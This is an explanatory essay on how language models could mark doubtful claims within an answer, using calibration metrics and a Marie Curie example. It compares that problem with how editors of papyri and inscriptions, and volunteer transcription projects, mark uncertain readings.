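# Marking uncertainty within a language model's answer: lessons from scholarly editing

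## What it means to mark doubt inside an answer

Products such as ChatGPT and Claude answer questions using a large language model, a program that generates text. Some statements in those answers are false. Researchers call these errors hallucinations, and newer models make fewer of them. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), that model made substantially fewer factual errors than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on conversations that ChatGPT users had flagged for mistakes. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, argue that most progress on factual questions answered without a search tool has come from storing more facts in the models, and that models have improved less at telling a stored fact from a guess. The remaining errors look just like the true statements around them.

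Marking doubt means flagging the words in doubt and stating the rest of the answer plainly. The mark can be a symbol, a tag, a number, a colour, or a word or phrase such as "probably". The words it covers form a span, a continuous stretch of text that may be as short as one number or as long as a sentence. A span may contain several claims, each a piece of information that can be true or false by itself.

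Suppose a user asks who Marie Curie was, and the model answers:

> Marie Curie was a physicist, born in Warsaw in 1867. She studied in Paris and married Pierre Curie in 1895. Together they discovered radium. She shared the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1901 and died in 1934.

The answer makes ten claims about Curie: her profession, place of birth, year of birth, studies in Paris, marriage to Pierre Curie, the year of the wedding, the discovery of radium, the shared prize, the year of the prize and the year of her death. Nine are true, but the year of the prize is wrong, since Curie shared the physics prize in 1903. *SPANUQ* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same wrong year to illustrate why the location of doubt matters. Its sample sentence about Curie gets an uncertainty score of 0.52 as a whole, on a scale from 0 to 1, which doesn't show which part is doubtful. Scored span by span,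 "Polish physicist" gets 0.08, "the Nobel Prize" 0.12 and "1901" 0.81.

### Five ways to treat one doubtful date

Assume that the system has some signal, like that 0.81, that the year is shaky. It could still respond in quite different ways.

| Treatment | What the reader sees |
|---|---|
| Assert | "She shared the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1901" |
| Hedge the whole answer | "Some of this may be wrong", followed by the biography unchanged |
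| Abstain | "I can't give a reliable biography of Marie Curie" |
| State it more vaguely | "She shared the Nobel Prize in Physics in the early 1900s" |
| Mark the date alone | "She shared the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1901 (year uncertain)" |

Plain assertion is the easiest to read, and it states the nine true claims without hedging. But it gives the reader no reason to check the prize year before the birth year, so a student who copies the paragraph also copies the error. Most leading models tend to answer this way, partly because common grading schemes give credit for a lucky guess and none for admitting ignorance. When Yona and colleagues plotted published results on a benchmark of short factual questions, most of these models rarely declined to answer and got many answers wrong.

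A warning over the whole answer is true but of little use to the reader. Even if it matches the real error rate exactly, it makes each claim look equally doubtful, so the reader either checks all ten claims or, more likely, learns to ignore the warning.

Abstaining means declining the whole question, so abstaining from a biography over one date removes nine true claims along with the false year, which is out of proportion. It may be reasonable for a question with a one-word answer, but even there the benefit is not obvious. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model abstained less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions without lookup and gave both more correct and more incorrect answers. Its net score was slightly lower, within the margin of error.

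The vaguer wording is true and keeps the prose clean. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) argues for it with a sentence that gives Amelia Earhart's profession, nationality and full date of birth. A model may be unsure of the day but quite sure of the month and year, so deleting the sentence, or even the whole date, discards good information. The paper also describes how Google's Bard chatbot, in February 2023, credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the "very first pictures" of a planet outside the solar system. Alphabet lost roughly $100 billion in market value as the mistake drew attention, and dropping the words "very first" would have avoided it. But a reader given only "the early 1900s" has no candidate year to look up and cannot tell whether the model was in doubt or merely being brief.

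With a mark on the date alone, the reader gets all ten claims and knows which one to check, which takes seconds with a search. Yona and colleagues argue that local flags, on one date or one line of code, need not get in the reader's way as constant hedging does. But the mark helps only if it is on the right claim. If it is on 1867, the reader wastes time checking a correct year. Leaving 1901 unmarked may do more harm than it would in an answer with no marks at all, because a reader who has seen doubts flagged elsewhere will probably assume an unflagged date is safe.

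Developers already ask for some of this. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave, calls for round numbers and words like "about" where a quantity is uncertain (OpenAI, 2025). It also allows a qualifier near the doubtful part of an answer. (OpenAI revised the document in August 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes*.) The same guidance ranks outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, a confident wrong answer. Applied to the prize year in a biography, this ranking places the correct year, 1903, marked as doubtful, above no year at all, and a wrong year such as 1901, also marked, below it. A marked guess is therefore worth including only if such guesses are right often enough.

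### Why a fluent sentence carries no sign of its support

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which can be words, parts of words or punctuation marks. At each step, it uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. The software then samples one token, meaning it picks one at random according to those probabilities, and adds it to the text before repeating the process. Suppose, for simplicity, that each year is a single token, and that after "shared the Nobel Prize in Physics in" the model gives the correct year, 1903, a probability of 0.5 and 1901 a probability of 0.3. The software will pick 1901 three times in ten. When it does, the sentence reads as smoothly as it would with the correct year, and the reader doesn't see either probability.

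The tone of a sentence is no guide to its reliability either. Models learn their style from text that is mostly authoritative in tone and seldom expresses doubt, so a model can sound like an encyclopedia whether or not it has learned the relevant fact.

Showing readers the token probabilities would be of limited help, because they mix doubt about facts with doubt about wording. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, point out that a model asked for the capital of France may begin "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris", so the probability is split among three openings that all give the same answer. In the Curie sentence, a correct word like "physicist" can look doubtful only because other words would also have fitted.

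One remedy is to sample the whole answer many times and compare the results by meaning. If seven of ten runs give 1903 and three give 1901, the model's self-consistency on 1903 is 70%. Nakkiran and colleagues measure confidence this way. They use a second model to reduce each sampled answer to a short canonical form, and take the share of answers with the most common form as the confidence. The method needs no access to the model's internals, but Zhang and colleagues put the extra computation at ten to twenty times that of a single answer.

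The other remedy is to examine the model's internal activations. Before producing each token, the model passes the text through a stack of layers, and each layer turns every token into a long list of numbers. These numbers are the activations, and researchers can train a small network, called a probe, to extract information from them. The probe in *SPANUQ* has about 25 million parameters, under 0.2% of the size of the model it was attached to, and outputs the boundaries of each span and an uncertainty score. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same possibility, that the activations encode a weak point in the reasoning while the text stays fluent and confident.

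Training can strengthen or damage such signals. After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually continue with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a person or a program scores each one, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI uses this method to teach its models to write out a long chain of reasoning before they reply. The effect on confidence depends on how answers are scored. If only correct answers receive points, a confident wrong guess scores no worse than an admission of doubt.

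### Confidence, calibration and three scores

A model's confidence is the probability it states or implies that a claim or answer is correct. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so about 70% of the claims it gives 70% confidence should be true. Nakkiran and colleagues tested models from 0.5 to 70 billion parameters on four sets of questions. Models that had only learned to predict text were well calibrated by the repeated-sampling measure, provided they replied in a word or a sentence. Further tuning with reinforcement learning and writing out the reasoning before answering each broke this calibration, and developers apply both to nearly every model the public uses.

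Five of the Curie claims show that a marking system needs more than calibration. The confidence values below are invented, and *y* is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. The last two columns show what happens if the model gives every claim a confidence of 0.8.

| Claim | *y* | Confidence *p* | (*p* − *y*)² | Uniform *p* | (*p* − *y*)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Born in Warsaw | 1 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.8 | 0.04 |
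| Married Pierre Curie | 1 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.8 | 0.04 |
| Shared the physics prize | 1 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.8 | 0.04 |
| Married in 1895 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.8 | 0.04 |
| Prize year was 1901 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| Average | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.136 | 0.8 | 0.160 |

The Brier score is the average of the squared gaps, so lower is better. The varied confidences score 0.136 and the uniform ones 0.160. If a claim has a true chance *q* of being correct and a stated confidence *p*, the expected squared gap is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). This is smallest when *p* equals *q*, so the score rewards honest confidences. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule, though they usually state it as a reward to maximise.

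To calculate expected calibration error (ECE), we group claims by similar confidence, find the gap between each group's average confidence and its share of true claims, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. The three claims marked 0.9 are all true, so their gap is 0.1. The two marked 0.6 and 0.7 average 0.65 and one is true, so their gap is 0.15. ECE is therefore 3/5 × 0.1 + 2/5 × 0.15 = 0.12. The uniform column has a better ECE of zero, because its five claims are all marked 0.8 and four are true.

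Yet the uniform column is useless for marking, since it gives no reason to pick out 1901. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well confidence separates true claims from false ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen true claim gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting half. The varied column has four true–false pairs. The true claim has higher confidence in three of them and lower confidence in the fourth, where the wedding year is at 0.6 and the prize year at 0.7, so AUROC is 0.75. In the uniform column all four pairs are ties, so AUROC is 0.5, the score expected from random guessing.

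Lowering the confidence in 1901 from 0.7 to 0.2 raises AUROC to a perfect 1.0 and reduces the Brier score to 0.046. ECE gets worse, rising from 0.12 to 0.18, because 0.2 and 0.6 now fall into separate groups of one claim each. Five claims are far too few for ECE, and even with thousands, the result depends somewhat on where the group boundaries lie.

The same split between calibration and ranking appears in real measurements. *BAS* (2026) reports that the raw confidence of five models on short factual questions typically had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 60 to 90 percentage points. Isotonic regression, fitted on a small set of checked answers, reduced that to low single digits. This method replaces each confidence value with one closer to the observed success rate and never reverses the order of two values. It can therefore repair calibration without moving any false claim below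 a true one that it had outranked.

The ranking is harder to fix. Yona and colleagues collected published AUROC values for factual questions and found most between 0.70 and 0.85. For biographies they cite 0.68 to 0.72, from GPT-4o-mini, which is now an old and small model. They then simulated a model that is wrong 25% of the time, with an AUROC of 0.71, and withheld its least confident answers until only 5% of the rest were wrong. This removed 52% of the correct answers. At an AUROC of 0.85 the loss was still about 28%, and it fell below 5% only at 0.95 or higher. This is the best argument for marking doubtful claims rather than withholding them, because a reader who sees a mark on a true claim may check it needlessly but still has the claim.

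Training can improve both properties together. Guo and colleagues used reinforcement learning with a reward based on both the correctness of an answer and the model's stated confidence. Accuracy rose only from 34.5% to 35.8%, but ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049 and the Brier score fell from 0.504 to 0.166. Giving every answer a confidence of 0.358 would produce a Brier score of about 0.230, far better than the untrained model's score but worse than the trained model's, so the trained model had done more than lower its confidence on every answer.

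None of these scores determines what a mark should mean. It could mean that marked claims turn out false more often than unmarked ones. Yona and colleagues prefer marks that describe the model, so that a hedge means the model would probably give a conflicting answer if asked again. They call this faithful uncertainty and argue that it is attainable because the words only have to match the model's internal state. But in the Curie example, if the model gives 1901 in ten runs out of ten, a faithful system leaves the date unmarked and the reader is misled. Yona and colleagues class such cases as honest mistakes, which only better knowledge can fix. A reader deciding what to look up needs to know which claims are more likely to be false, and faithful marks show this only to the extent that the model's consistent answers also tend to be true.

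### Why edited texts are a useful comparison

Scholars who publish damaged inscriptions, papyri and manuscripts have long faced a version of this problem. An editor with a torn papyrus cannot wait for the missing piece to turn up, and refusing to publish would deprive readers of the lines that survive. Printing a smooth, complete text would pass off the editor's guesses as the ancient author's words, and a general warning in the preface would leave readers unsure which lines to trust. So editors print what they can and mark the exact places where the evidence is weak, using different signs for different kinds of problem. An editor can see the hole in the papyrus, and a sceptical colleague can check it. A model answering from memory has no damaged object to examine, so the point where its knowledge ends has to be estimated before anyone can mark it, and this limitation affects everything a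 model might borrow from editors.

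## How editors mark doubtful readings, restorations and gaps

In the third century BCE, Zenodotus of Ephesus, the first head of the Library of Alexandria, edited Homer and put a short dash, the obelos, in the margin beside verses he thought were not genuine. Aristarchus of Samothrace, who headed the library in the following century, used a fuller system. He put an obelos beside a verse he suspected but did not want to delete, and an asteriskos beside a verse that also occurs elsewhere in the poems. The two signs together meant that the verse was a repetition and did not belong where it stood. An arrowhead, the diple, referred the reader to a note in a commentary, and a dotted diple marked a verse where Aristarchus's text differed from that of Zenodotus.

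With these Aristarchian signs, editors could mark a suspect verse without removing it, and readers could judge it for themselves. But each sign covered a whole verse and mostly marked doubt about whether the verse was Homer's. An editor of a torn papyrus has to work out which letters are on it, and may be sure of one letter and unsure of the next.

Nineteenth-century editors of papyri and inscriptions had signs for that problem too, but not all used the same ones, so a bracket or a dot could mean different things in different editions. They also disagreed about what was worth marking. Stolk (2018), in *Encoding Linguistic Variation in Greek Documentary Papyri*, quotes the editor of the London papyri, Frederic Kenyon, who in 1893 declined to "disfigure the pages" by flagging every misspelling. Editors in Berlin in the same decade printed the standard spellings in notes below the text. In September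 1931 the papyrologists at a congress of orientalists in Leiden agreed on one set of signs for papyri, inscriptions and literary works. The scheme appeared in print the next year, and scholars now call it the Leiden Conventions or the Leiden system.

### One damaged line, sign by sign

The emperor Augustus left an account of his own career, the *Res Gestae* ("things done"). The bronze original in Rome is lost, and editors work from stone copies in what is now Turkey. A temple in Ankara has the text in Latin and in a Greek translation, and Latin fragments survive from Antioch in Pisidia. In chapter 34 Augustus says that after ending the civil wars, when he had power over everything by everyone's consent, he handed the state to the senate and people. The Latin text in Ankara has a hole in the phrase about his power, between *universorum* ("of everyone") and the letters *ium*.

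The table shows how an editor would print that phrase in different situations. The last three rows are imaginary.

| State of the stone | Edited text | What the editor means |
|---|---|---|
| Every letter is clear | universorum | No sign: the editor has no doubt about the reading |
| A hole with room for about fourteen letters | universorum [± 14]ium | A gap: missing text that the editor leaves unfilled, with its approximate size |
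| The same hole | universorum [potens rerum omn]ium | A restoration: lost text that the editor supplies, here "in control of all things" |
| Traces that could be *t* or *i* | [po]ṭens | A doubtful reading: the traces are not enough to identify the letter without the context |
| A break of unknown length | universorum [- - -] | A gap whose size the editor cannot estimate |
| The mason skipped a letter | om⟨n⟩ium | An addition: the *n* was never on the stone |
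| A legible word that makes no sense | †potrus† rerum omnium | A corrupt word that the editor can neither accept nor correct |

The doubtful *t* comes from Antioch, where a fragment preserves the end of the word. Alison Cooley's edition, reprinted in Judaism and Rome's *Res Gestae Divi Augusti, chapter 34* (2022), prints [po]tens, with a plain *t* after two missing letters. Höbenreich (2022), in *Res Gestae Divi Augusti 34,1*, reports that another scholar, Costabile, compared the letter shapes and read the letter as an *i*. That makes the word [pot]iens, a very rare form with much the same meaning, with three letters missing instead of two. An editor who could not decide would print the *t* with a dot under it.

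Editors also use dots on their own, one for each letter. Dots outside brackets mark letters whose surviving traces nobody can read, while dots inside square brackets mark letters lost along with the surface. A better photograph may help later scholars read faint ink, but it can't recover letters where the surface is gone.

The size of a gap helps later scholars test a proposed restoration. In *Guidelines for Editing Papyri*, presented to the international association of papyrologists in 2022, Fournet, Ast and colleagues use ±6 for a gap of five to seven letters. They warn that even an exact-looking number is an estimate, since some letters are wider than others. The count is of little help in chapter 34, where the main candidates for the hole at Ancyra are *potens rerum omn* (14 letters) and *potitus rerum omn* (15). Chapter 12 has an easier case, a hole followed by a surviving *e*. The nineteenth-century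 historian Theodor Mommsen filled it with *senatus consulto eodem tempor* (26 letters), and Volkmann later proposed *ex senatus auctoritat* (19). According to Rowe's *Reconsidering the Auctoritas of Augustus* (2013), the latest editors of the Ankara inscriptions prefer Mommsen's version because it fits the space better and is closer to the Greek.

Editors use angle brackets to correct a slip by the person who wrote the text, not to mark damage. Sometimes the rest of the text confirms the correction. Fournet and colleagues illustrate their signs with an invented tax receipt in which the scribe records one payment of 10½ carats, a unit of money, and a second of a quarter of a carat. The editor decides that the scribe forgot a word and prints "⟨half⟩" before the quarter, which makes the payments add up to the receipt's stated total of 11¼ carats (10½ + ½ + ¼). If the scribe wrote a word twice,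 the editor uses braces, as in {word}. Both pairs of brackets have changed their meaning since 1931. The scholars at that year's meeting were thinking of copied manuscripts, and intended the braces for passages that later copyists had inserted into an author's work. Stolk explains that such passages are uncommon in everyday documents like receipts, so papyrologists took over the signs for ordinary slips of the pen.

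Editors of literary works use daggers, which descend from the Alexandrian obelos, to mark passages where every letter is legible but the words cannot be right and no correction is convincing. Unlike a dot or a bracket, daggers show that the editor knows exactly what the source has and rejects it. They are not part of the Leiden scheme, which left corrupt passages to the notes.

Fournet and colleagues say that a restoration printed in the text should be as probable as possible. They advise moving weaker suggestions to the commentary or, if the editor insists on keeping one in the text, adding a question mark after it, as in [potitus? rerum omn]ium. They allow an exception for damaged prose works, where an editor may fill whole lines to show how wide the column was. The words are then only an example of what could have stood there.

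Most of these marks disappear in translation. Fournet and colleagues ask for question marks to be carried over into the translated text, but note that most editors leave restorations unmarked there. Cooley's English version of chapter 34 has "I had power over everything" with no brackets, although the Latin phrase has a gap in each of its three words.

### Rival readings and the names behind them

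An underdot or a bracket shows where the trouble is but offers no alternative. For that, readers turn to the critical apparatus, a block of very short notes printed with the text. Each note repeats a word from the text and lists the other readings that scholars have proposed, with their names. A note on the disputed word in chapter 34 might look like this:

> potens *Botteri* : potiens *Costabile* : potitus *Mommsen* : compos *Schönbauer*

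*Potitus* means "having gained possession" and *compos* "in possession". Adcock, in *The Interpretation of Res Gestae Divi Augusti, 34. 1*, explains that Schönbauer took *compos* from the Greek translation and preferred it because it did not suggest force. The apparatus has no room for such reasons, which go into the commentary, and it does not indicate how likely each reading is. A specialist can consider who proposed each reading and look up the arguments, but other readers learn only that the word is disputed and has four candidates.

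Fournet and colleagues want the main text of a papyrus edition to reproduce what the scribe wrote, errors included, and also to be intelligible to someone who is not a papyrologist. Those aims conflict, and they describe the apparatus as a "valve" between the two. The scribe's odd spelling stays in the text, and the standard form goes in the apparatus after "l.", for the Latin *lege*, "read". Stolk counted more than 120,000 of these notes in the digital editions, 92% of all editors' corrections to the language of papyri. The apparatus includes earlier editors' readings mainly when someone publishes a text for the second time. In one example from the guidelines, the note on a potsherd with a few words of Greek gives three successive readings. The first editor read "of Solomon", and two later scholars read "Solomon the" followed by an abbreviated title.

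### When a missing piece turns up

Mommsen edited the Ancyra text in 1865 and again in 1883, and filled the gap in chapter 34 with *potitus rerum omn*. This was reasonable, because the Greek translation survives at this point and uses a phrase that commonly describes a general taking control of a city, which *potitus* matches well. According to Höbenreich, scholars repeatedly questioned the restoration but kept it for 120 years. Adcock, writing before the decisive find, saw "very little doubt" about the Latin text and mentioned only Schönbauer's *compos* as an exception.

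Then a team led by Botteri examined 270 fragments from Antioch. One fitted the gap in the Latin and had the end of *potens* on it, or of *potiens* if Costabile is right. Either way, *potitus* was wrong. *Potitus* had made Augustus seem to describe how he acquired his power, and historians had long argued over how that could have been legal. With *potens*, as Judaism and Rome puts it, he says only that he had full control once the wars were over.

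The fragments from Antioch confirmed the next two words of Mommsen's restoration, *rerum omnium*. Cooley's text prints them as re[ru]m om[n]ium. Only *ium* survives at Ancyra, so the other letters outside the brackets must come from Antioch, the only other place where the Latin has been found. Mommsen was therefore right about two words and wrong about one, but a single pair of brackets had covered all three, so a reader could not have told which was the weak one. A question mark after *potitus* would have marked that word as more doubtful than the others.

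The mistake might have been caught earlier, because the available evidence supported *potitus* less strongly than it seemed to. Both Mommsen's *potitus* and the correct reading, *potens*, fitted the space, the grammar and the Greek translation. Höbenreich cites the French editor John Scheid for the view that the Greek phrase can also mean simply being in possession. An editor who finds a restoration that passes every test may still need to look for another that also passes.

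Papyrologists have a way to show that a word is no longer a guess. Fournet and colleagues recommend half-brackets for text that is missing from one copy but preserved in another. Applied to the stone at Ancyra, their system would give:

> universorum [po]⌊tens re⌋[ru]⌊m om⌋[n]ium

The half-brackets mark letters that come from Antioch, and the full brackets mark letters that the editor supplied. Fournet and colleagues use half-brackets only for text taken from copies and drafts of the same document. If an editor fills a gap with a formula from other documents of that type, the words stay in full brackets, since the scribe may have departed from the formula.

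### Digital editions

A printed sign has to be short, and a computer file has no such limit. Many editors now prepare texts in EpiDoc, an encoding scheme for inscriptions and papyri. They place labels around stretches of text, and software converts the labels into dots and brackets. A name with an unclear first letter and three lost ones looks like this in the file:

`<unclear>T</unclear><supplied reason="lost">rai</supplied>ani`

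On screen, the encoded word appears as Ṭ[rai]ani, "of Trajan". EpiDoc is a stricter version of a general scheme from the Text Encoding Initiative (TEI), an organisation that publishes guidelines for encoding texts. The general scheme allows encoders to put almost anything inside the "unclear" label. EpiDoc's *Ambiguous Characters (Leiden underdotted)* (2025) restricts the label to individual characters that are badly written or in poor physical condition. An editor who can read a word clearly but does not know whether it is a name must record that doubt separately, in an attribute called "cert" (for certainty). If an unclear stretch runs across several words, the editor must label the letters of each word separately, so that the label never encloses an interpretation.

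The same attribute can mark a restoration as tentative. Tupman (2026), in *Editorial restoration*, gives the example of a stone with the letters *Bon*, where the editor suggests the name Bonifatius. If the editor marks the supplied letters `cert="low"`, one house style prints Bon[ifatius?], another puts the question mark in round brackets, and a third puts it at the start, as in [?abc]. The file is the same in each case, so a publisher can change the sign without asking the editor to reconsider the judgement.

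The Text Encoding Initiative's *Certainty, Precision, and Responsibility* shows how to record doubt in detail, using two invented sentences: "Elizabeth went to Essex. She had always liked Essex." Essex could be the county or the earl. The encoder can attach a statement to the first "Essex" that specifies whether the doubt is about the type of thing it names, where the name begins or ends, or whether the word itself is correct. The encoder can also give each interpretation a degree of confidence between 0 and 1, such as 0.6 for the county and 0.4 for the earl.

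The doubt about the second "Essex" is connected to the doubt about the first. If the encoder treated the two mentions as independent, giving each a probability of 0.6 for the county and 0.4 for the earl, the probability that one was the county and the other the earl would be 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48, though the encoder considers that combination impossible. TEI therefore allows conditional statements, such as that if the first is the county, the second is too, with a degree of 1.0. The probabilities become 0.6 for two counties, 0.4 for two earls and zero for a mixture. Errors in a biography by a language model are similarly connected when one wrong date leads to another.

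TEI also distinguishes certainty from precision. An encoder can be quite sure that an event happened "about fifty years after the death of Augustus", even though that date is imprecise. An exact year may still be wrong. A separate label records who is responsible for what, so one person can be named as responsible for transcribing a word and another for identifying it as a place name.

All these numbers are opinions. TEI describes the 0.6 for Essex as a probability "assessed in some subjective way", and the scheme doesn't check such values against the truth or each other. In another TEI example, the encoder gives two expansions of the abbreviation SGML confidences of 0.9 and 0.5. If only one expansion can be right, these values cannot be probabilities, because they add up to 1.4. The fine scale is useful only if the encoder can tell 0.6 from 0.8, and an editor who merely feels uneasy about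 a restoration may do better with EpiDoc's plain "low".

### What a dot asserts

The dot under a letter is perhaps the most common sign in papyrus editions, according to Youtie's *Text and Context in Transcribing Papyri* (1966), but its definition varies. In EpiDoc, it means that traces of a letter survive but would be ambiguous outside their context. A pop-up note in Trismegistos' *TM 44881*, an entry in a large database of ancient texts, explains dotted letters as "legible in context only". Fournet and colleagues call them letters "the reading of which is doubtful". This last definition differs from the other two, because a letter can be illegible by itself but certain in its sentence, like a smudged *u* after a *q*.

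In the invented tax receipt, the first four letters of the taxpayer's name are badly damaged and the rest is clear. The traces could fit either Cornelius or Aurelius. The next word is his father's name, Philantinoos. The editor prints Cornelius because Aurelius was a family name, which does not suit that position, and other documents mention a Cornelius son of Philantinoos. The editor may be almost certain of the name, but Fournet and colleagues still insist on dots under all four letters, because the certainty comes from the context and not from the ink. They quote an earlier papyrologist, van Groningen, who called the dot "the papyrologist's conscience".

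On this view, a dot describes the evidence without indicating how likely the reading is to be right. Another papyrologist can use the dots to see where to look again. But a historian who only wants the taxpayer's name could easily mistake four dots in a row for a warning that the name is probably wrong. The report's biography of Marie Curie would have the same problem if a mark on a date could mean either "I have no direct record of this" or "this may well be false".

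Youtie doubted that editors used the dot with any single meaning. Sometimes, he wrote, the surviving strokes do not match the usual form of the letter, and sometimes they would suit several letters equally well. The reader sees the same dot in both cases and can infer only that something bothered the editor. He explained that editors cannot get far by identifying letters one at a time. They have to guess what the scribe meant to say, predict the next words and check them against the ink. Where the ink is poor, they rely mostly on the prediction. A passage full of dots is therefore probably a reconstruction, in which the editor has kept a continuous meaning with very little on the papyrus to support it.

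Youtie reports that many readings printed without dots were also later proved partly or entirely wrong. This did not surprise him, since editors reach true and false readings by the same process. An editor with the wrong idea of the text will see letters that confirm it, and will see them clearly. Dots and similar marks can record only the doubts an editor has, so a confident editor's mistakes go unmarked. Similarly, if a language model gives the same wrong year every time it is asked, comparing its answers will not reveal the error.

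One safeguard is to make editors record what they see before they interpret it. For newly discovered literary works, Fournet and colleagues describe a layout with two transcripts side by side. The first contains only the letters the editor can identify for certain, with a bare dot for every trace that needs context to identify. The second adds word divisions, accents and restorations. Notes describe the physical form of each trace marked by a dot, such as the lower part of a slanting stroke, so that readers can check whether it suits the letter in the second transcript. The papyrologist Eric Turner, whom they quote, valued the exercise because it forces transcribers to separate what they see from what they "would like to see". The two transcripts take up a lot of space, and the guidelines accept a single one where a text is long or nearly complete.

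### Why papyrologists want more than Leiden

Fournet and colleagues call the Leiden system "a rather minimalist platform". They complain that editors apply it in different ways. Italian editions kept using asterisks for illegible letters until the 1980s, and Costabile's text of chapter 34, as Höbenreich reproduces it, has bold type where the Leiden system would have dots. Fournet and colleagues also complain that the system deals mainly with brackets and dots in the text itself. Since 1931 papyrologists have become more interested in the papyrus as an object, including its layout, its joins and how the scribe made corrections, and the system does not cover how to describe these.

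Some of their additions separate doubts that the older signs had run together. Scribes often used symbols for common words, and editors write the word out in round brackets. If they were unsure, some put dots under every letter of the word, which left the reader to guess whether the symbol was hard to see or hard to understand. The guidelines replace the dots with a question mark and give its position a meaning. For a symbol that stands for "for", the two cases are:

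| Edited text | What the editor doubts |
|---|---|
| (for?) | The symbol is hard to read, but the editor thinks it is the one for "for" |
| (for)? | The symbol is clear, but the editor is not sure what it stands for |

The position of a single question mark expresses the distinction that EpiDoc draws between "unclear" and "cert". This notation is compact but easy to get wrong, because moving the mark by one place changes the meaning, and a reader who does not know the rule will not see the difference.

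More categories also give editors more to disagree about. Stolk found this in the online editing system for papyri, which asked users to distinguish outright slips by the scribe from non-standard spellings. Of the 140 corrections that still had the tag for slips, about 50 were spellings that reflect changes in pronunciation, and another 41 concerned word endings, many of which also fit the definition poorly. In one case, the printed edition gave the standard forms of the words in a short phrase in a single note, but the person who digitised it tagged one word as a slip and two as non-standard spellings. Stolk blames the lack of a clear definition, which left the choice to each user.

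Youtie wrote that anyone who checks another scholar's transcription against the papyrus will find it difficult or impossible to agree on which letters should have a dot, and that editors do not even agree with themselves "from one day to another". He attributed the differences to personality, because some people are readier to doubt than others. Yet the same scholars often agree on the words, and in that case Youtie advised readers to trust that agreement and pay less attention to the disagreement over the dots. Self-consistency relies on similar reasoning, giving more weight to agreement between repeated answers than to how confident any one of them sounds.

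Youtie relies on long experience and gives no figures. Stolk's figures concern spelling and grammar, not whether editors agree about damaged letters. The discovery at Antioch tested only one famous phrase, far too little to give a success rate. None of this evidence shows how often a dotted letter or a bracketed word turns out to be right, or whether restorations with a question mark fail more often than those without. Someone could answer the second question by collecting enough finds like the Antioch fragment and counting the confirmed and refuted words in each group. Agreement on dots would be harder to study from published editions, because Fournet and colleagues advise editors to keep the apparatus short by omitting earlier readings that differ only in their dots.

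## How volunteers and machines record doubt when they transcribe

Libraries and archives hold far more handwriting than their staff can transcribe, so many of them now put images of the pages online and ask volunteers to do it. Most volunteers have never seen an underdot, and some will transcribe only a line or two. The organisers therefore keep very few of the scholarly signs, and several projects have none for a doubtful reading.

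*Transcribe Bentham*, which University College London opened to the public in 2010, stays closest to scholarly practice. Its volunteers transcribe the papers of the philosopher Jeremy Bentham and add TEI labels. A volunteer who has guessed a word but isn't sure of it can put it inside an "unclear" label. EpiDoc's stricter rule does not apply, so the label can enclose a whole word, whether the doubt comes from faint ink, Bentham's handwriting or an unfamiliar name.

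Projects on Zooniverse, the largest platform for volunteer research, took a different approach. *Transforming Libraries and Archives through Crowdsourcing* (Van Hyning, Blickhan and colleagues, 2017) reports that typing labels by hand had put many people off earlier projects. In *Shakespeare's World*, which ran from 2015 to 2019 on letters and recipes from the Folger Shakespeare Library, volunteers clicked on either side of a word, phrase or line they felt able to read, and typed only that. Van Hyning and colleagues found that this freedom led to fewer forced readings.

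When a volunteer skips a word, there is no record of why. The word may have been illegible, or the volunteer may have stopped transcribing. A blank is therefore more ambiguous than an editor's gap. On an earlier project with British war diaries, volunteers mostly transcribed dates, times and places, which need no special knowledge, and much of the other text got only one or two transcriptions.

*Ancient Lives*, another Zooniverse project, asked people to transcribe Greek papyri one letter at a time by matching shapes to an on-screen keyboard, which required no knowledge of Greek. Volunteers who knew no Greek were poor judges of what a sentence should say, but they also avoided the papyrologist's habit of seeing the letters that the sentence requires.

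Rules for recording doubt vary between institutions. The American Philosophical Society's *Transcription Conventions and Guidelines* (2025) ask for one underscore inside square brackets for each illegible character, as in [__]. This records the estimated size of a gap, as scholarly editors do. The guidelines also put square brackets around crossed-out words that are still readable, though a papyrologist would take the brackets to mean that the words had been restored. At the Missouri State Archives, volunteers copy death certificates into a web form with 21 fields, and the archive looks for uncertain readings by comparing what different people typed.

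### One checker for every transcript

Staff at *Transcribe Bentham* compare each submitted transcript with the manuscript image and correct it. They lock the transcript if it is good enough for public searching and for editors to build on, but leave it open for further work if too much is missing or unclear. By November 2017 they had approved 94% of the manuscripts that volunteers had wholly or partly transcribed.

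In *‘Making such bargain’*, Causer, Grint and colleagues counted every change that staff made to 4,364 approved transcripts between October 2012 and June 2014. Staff made 13,279 changes to the wording, about one for every 89 of the transcripts' 1.18 million words. They left the wording of 46% of the transcripts unchanged and made one to five changes in another 40%. Only 8% needed ten or more, usually because the volunteer had missed a passage or could not read it.

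The labels caused more trouble than the handwriting. Staff made 21,056 changes to them, and spent an average of six minutes checking each transcript until July 2013. The project then gave volunteers a better interface, with a preview of how their labels would look, and the average fell to 2 minutes 21 seconds. It fell partly because the manuscripts were shorter and the checkers more experienced, but the number of label corrections per transcript also halved.

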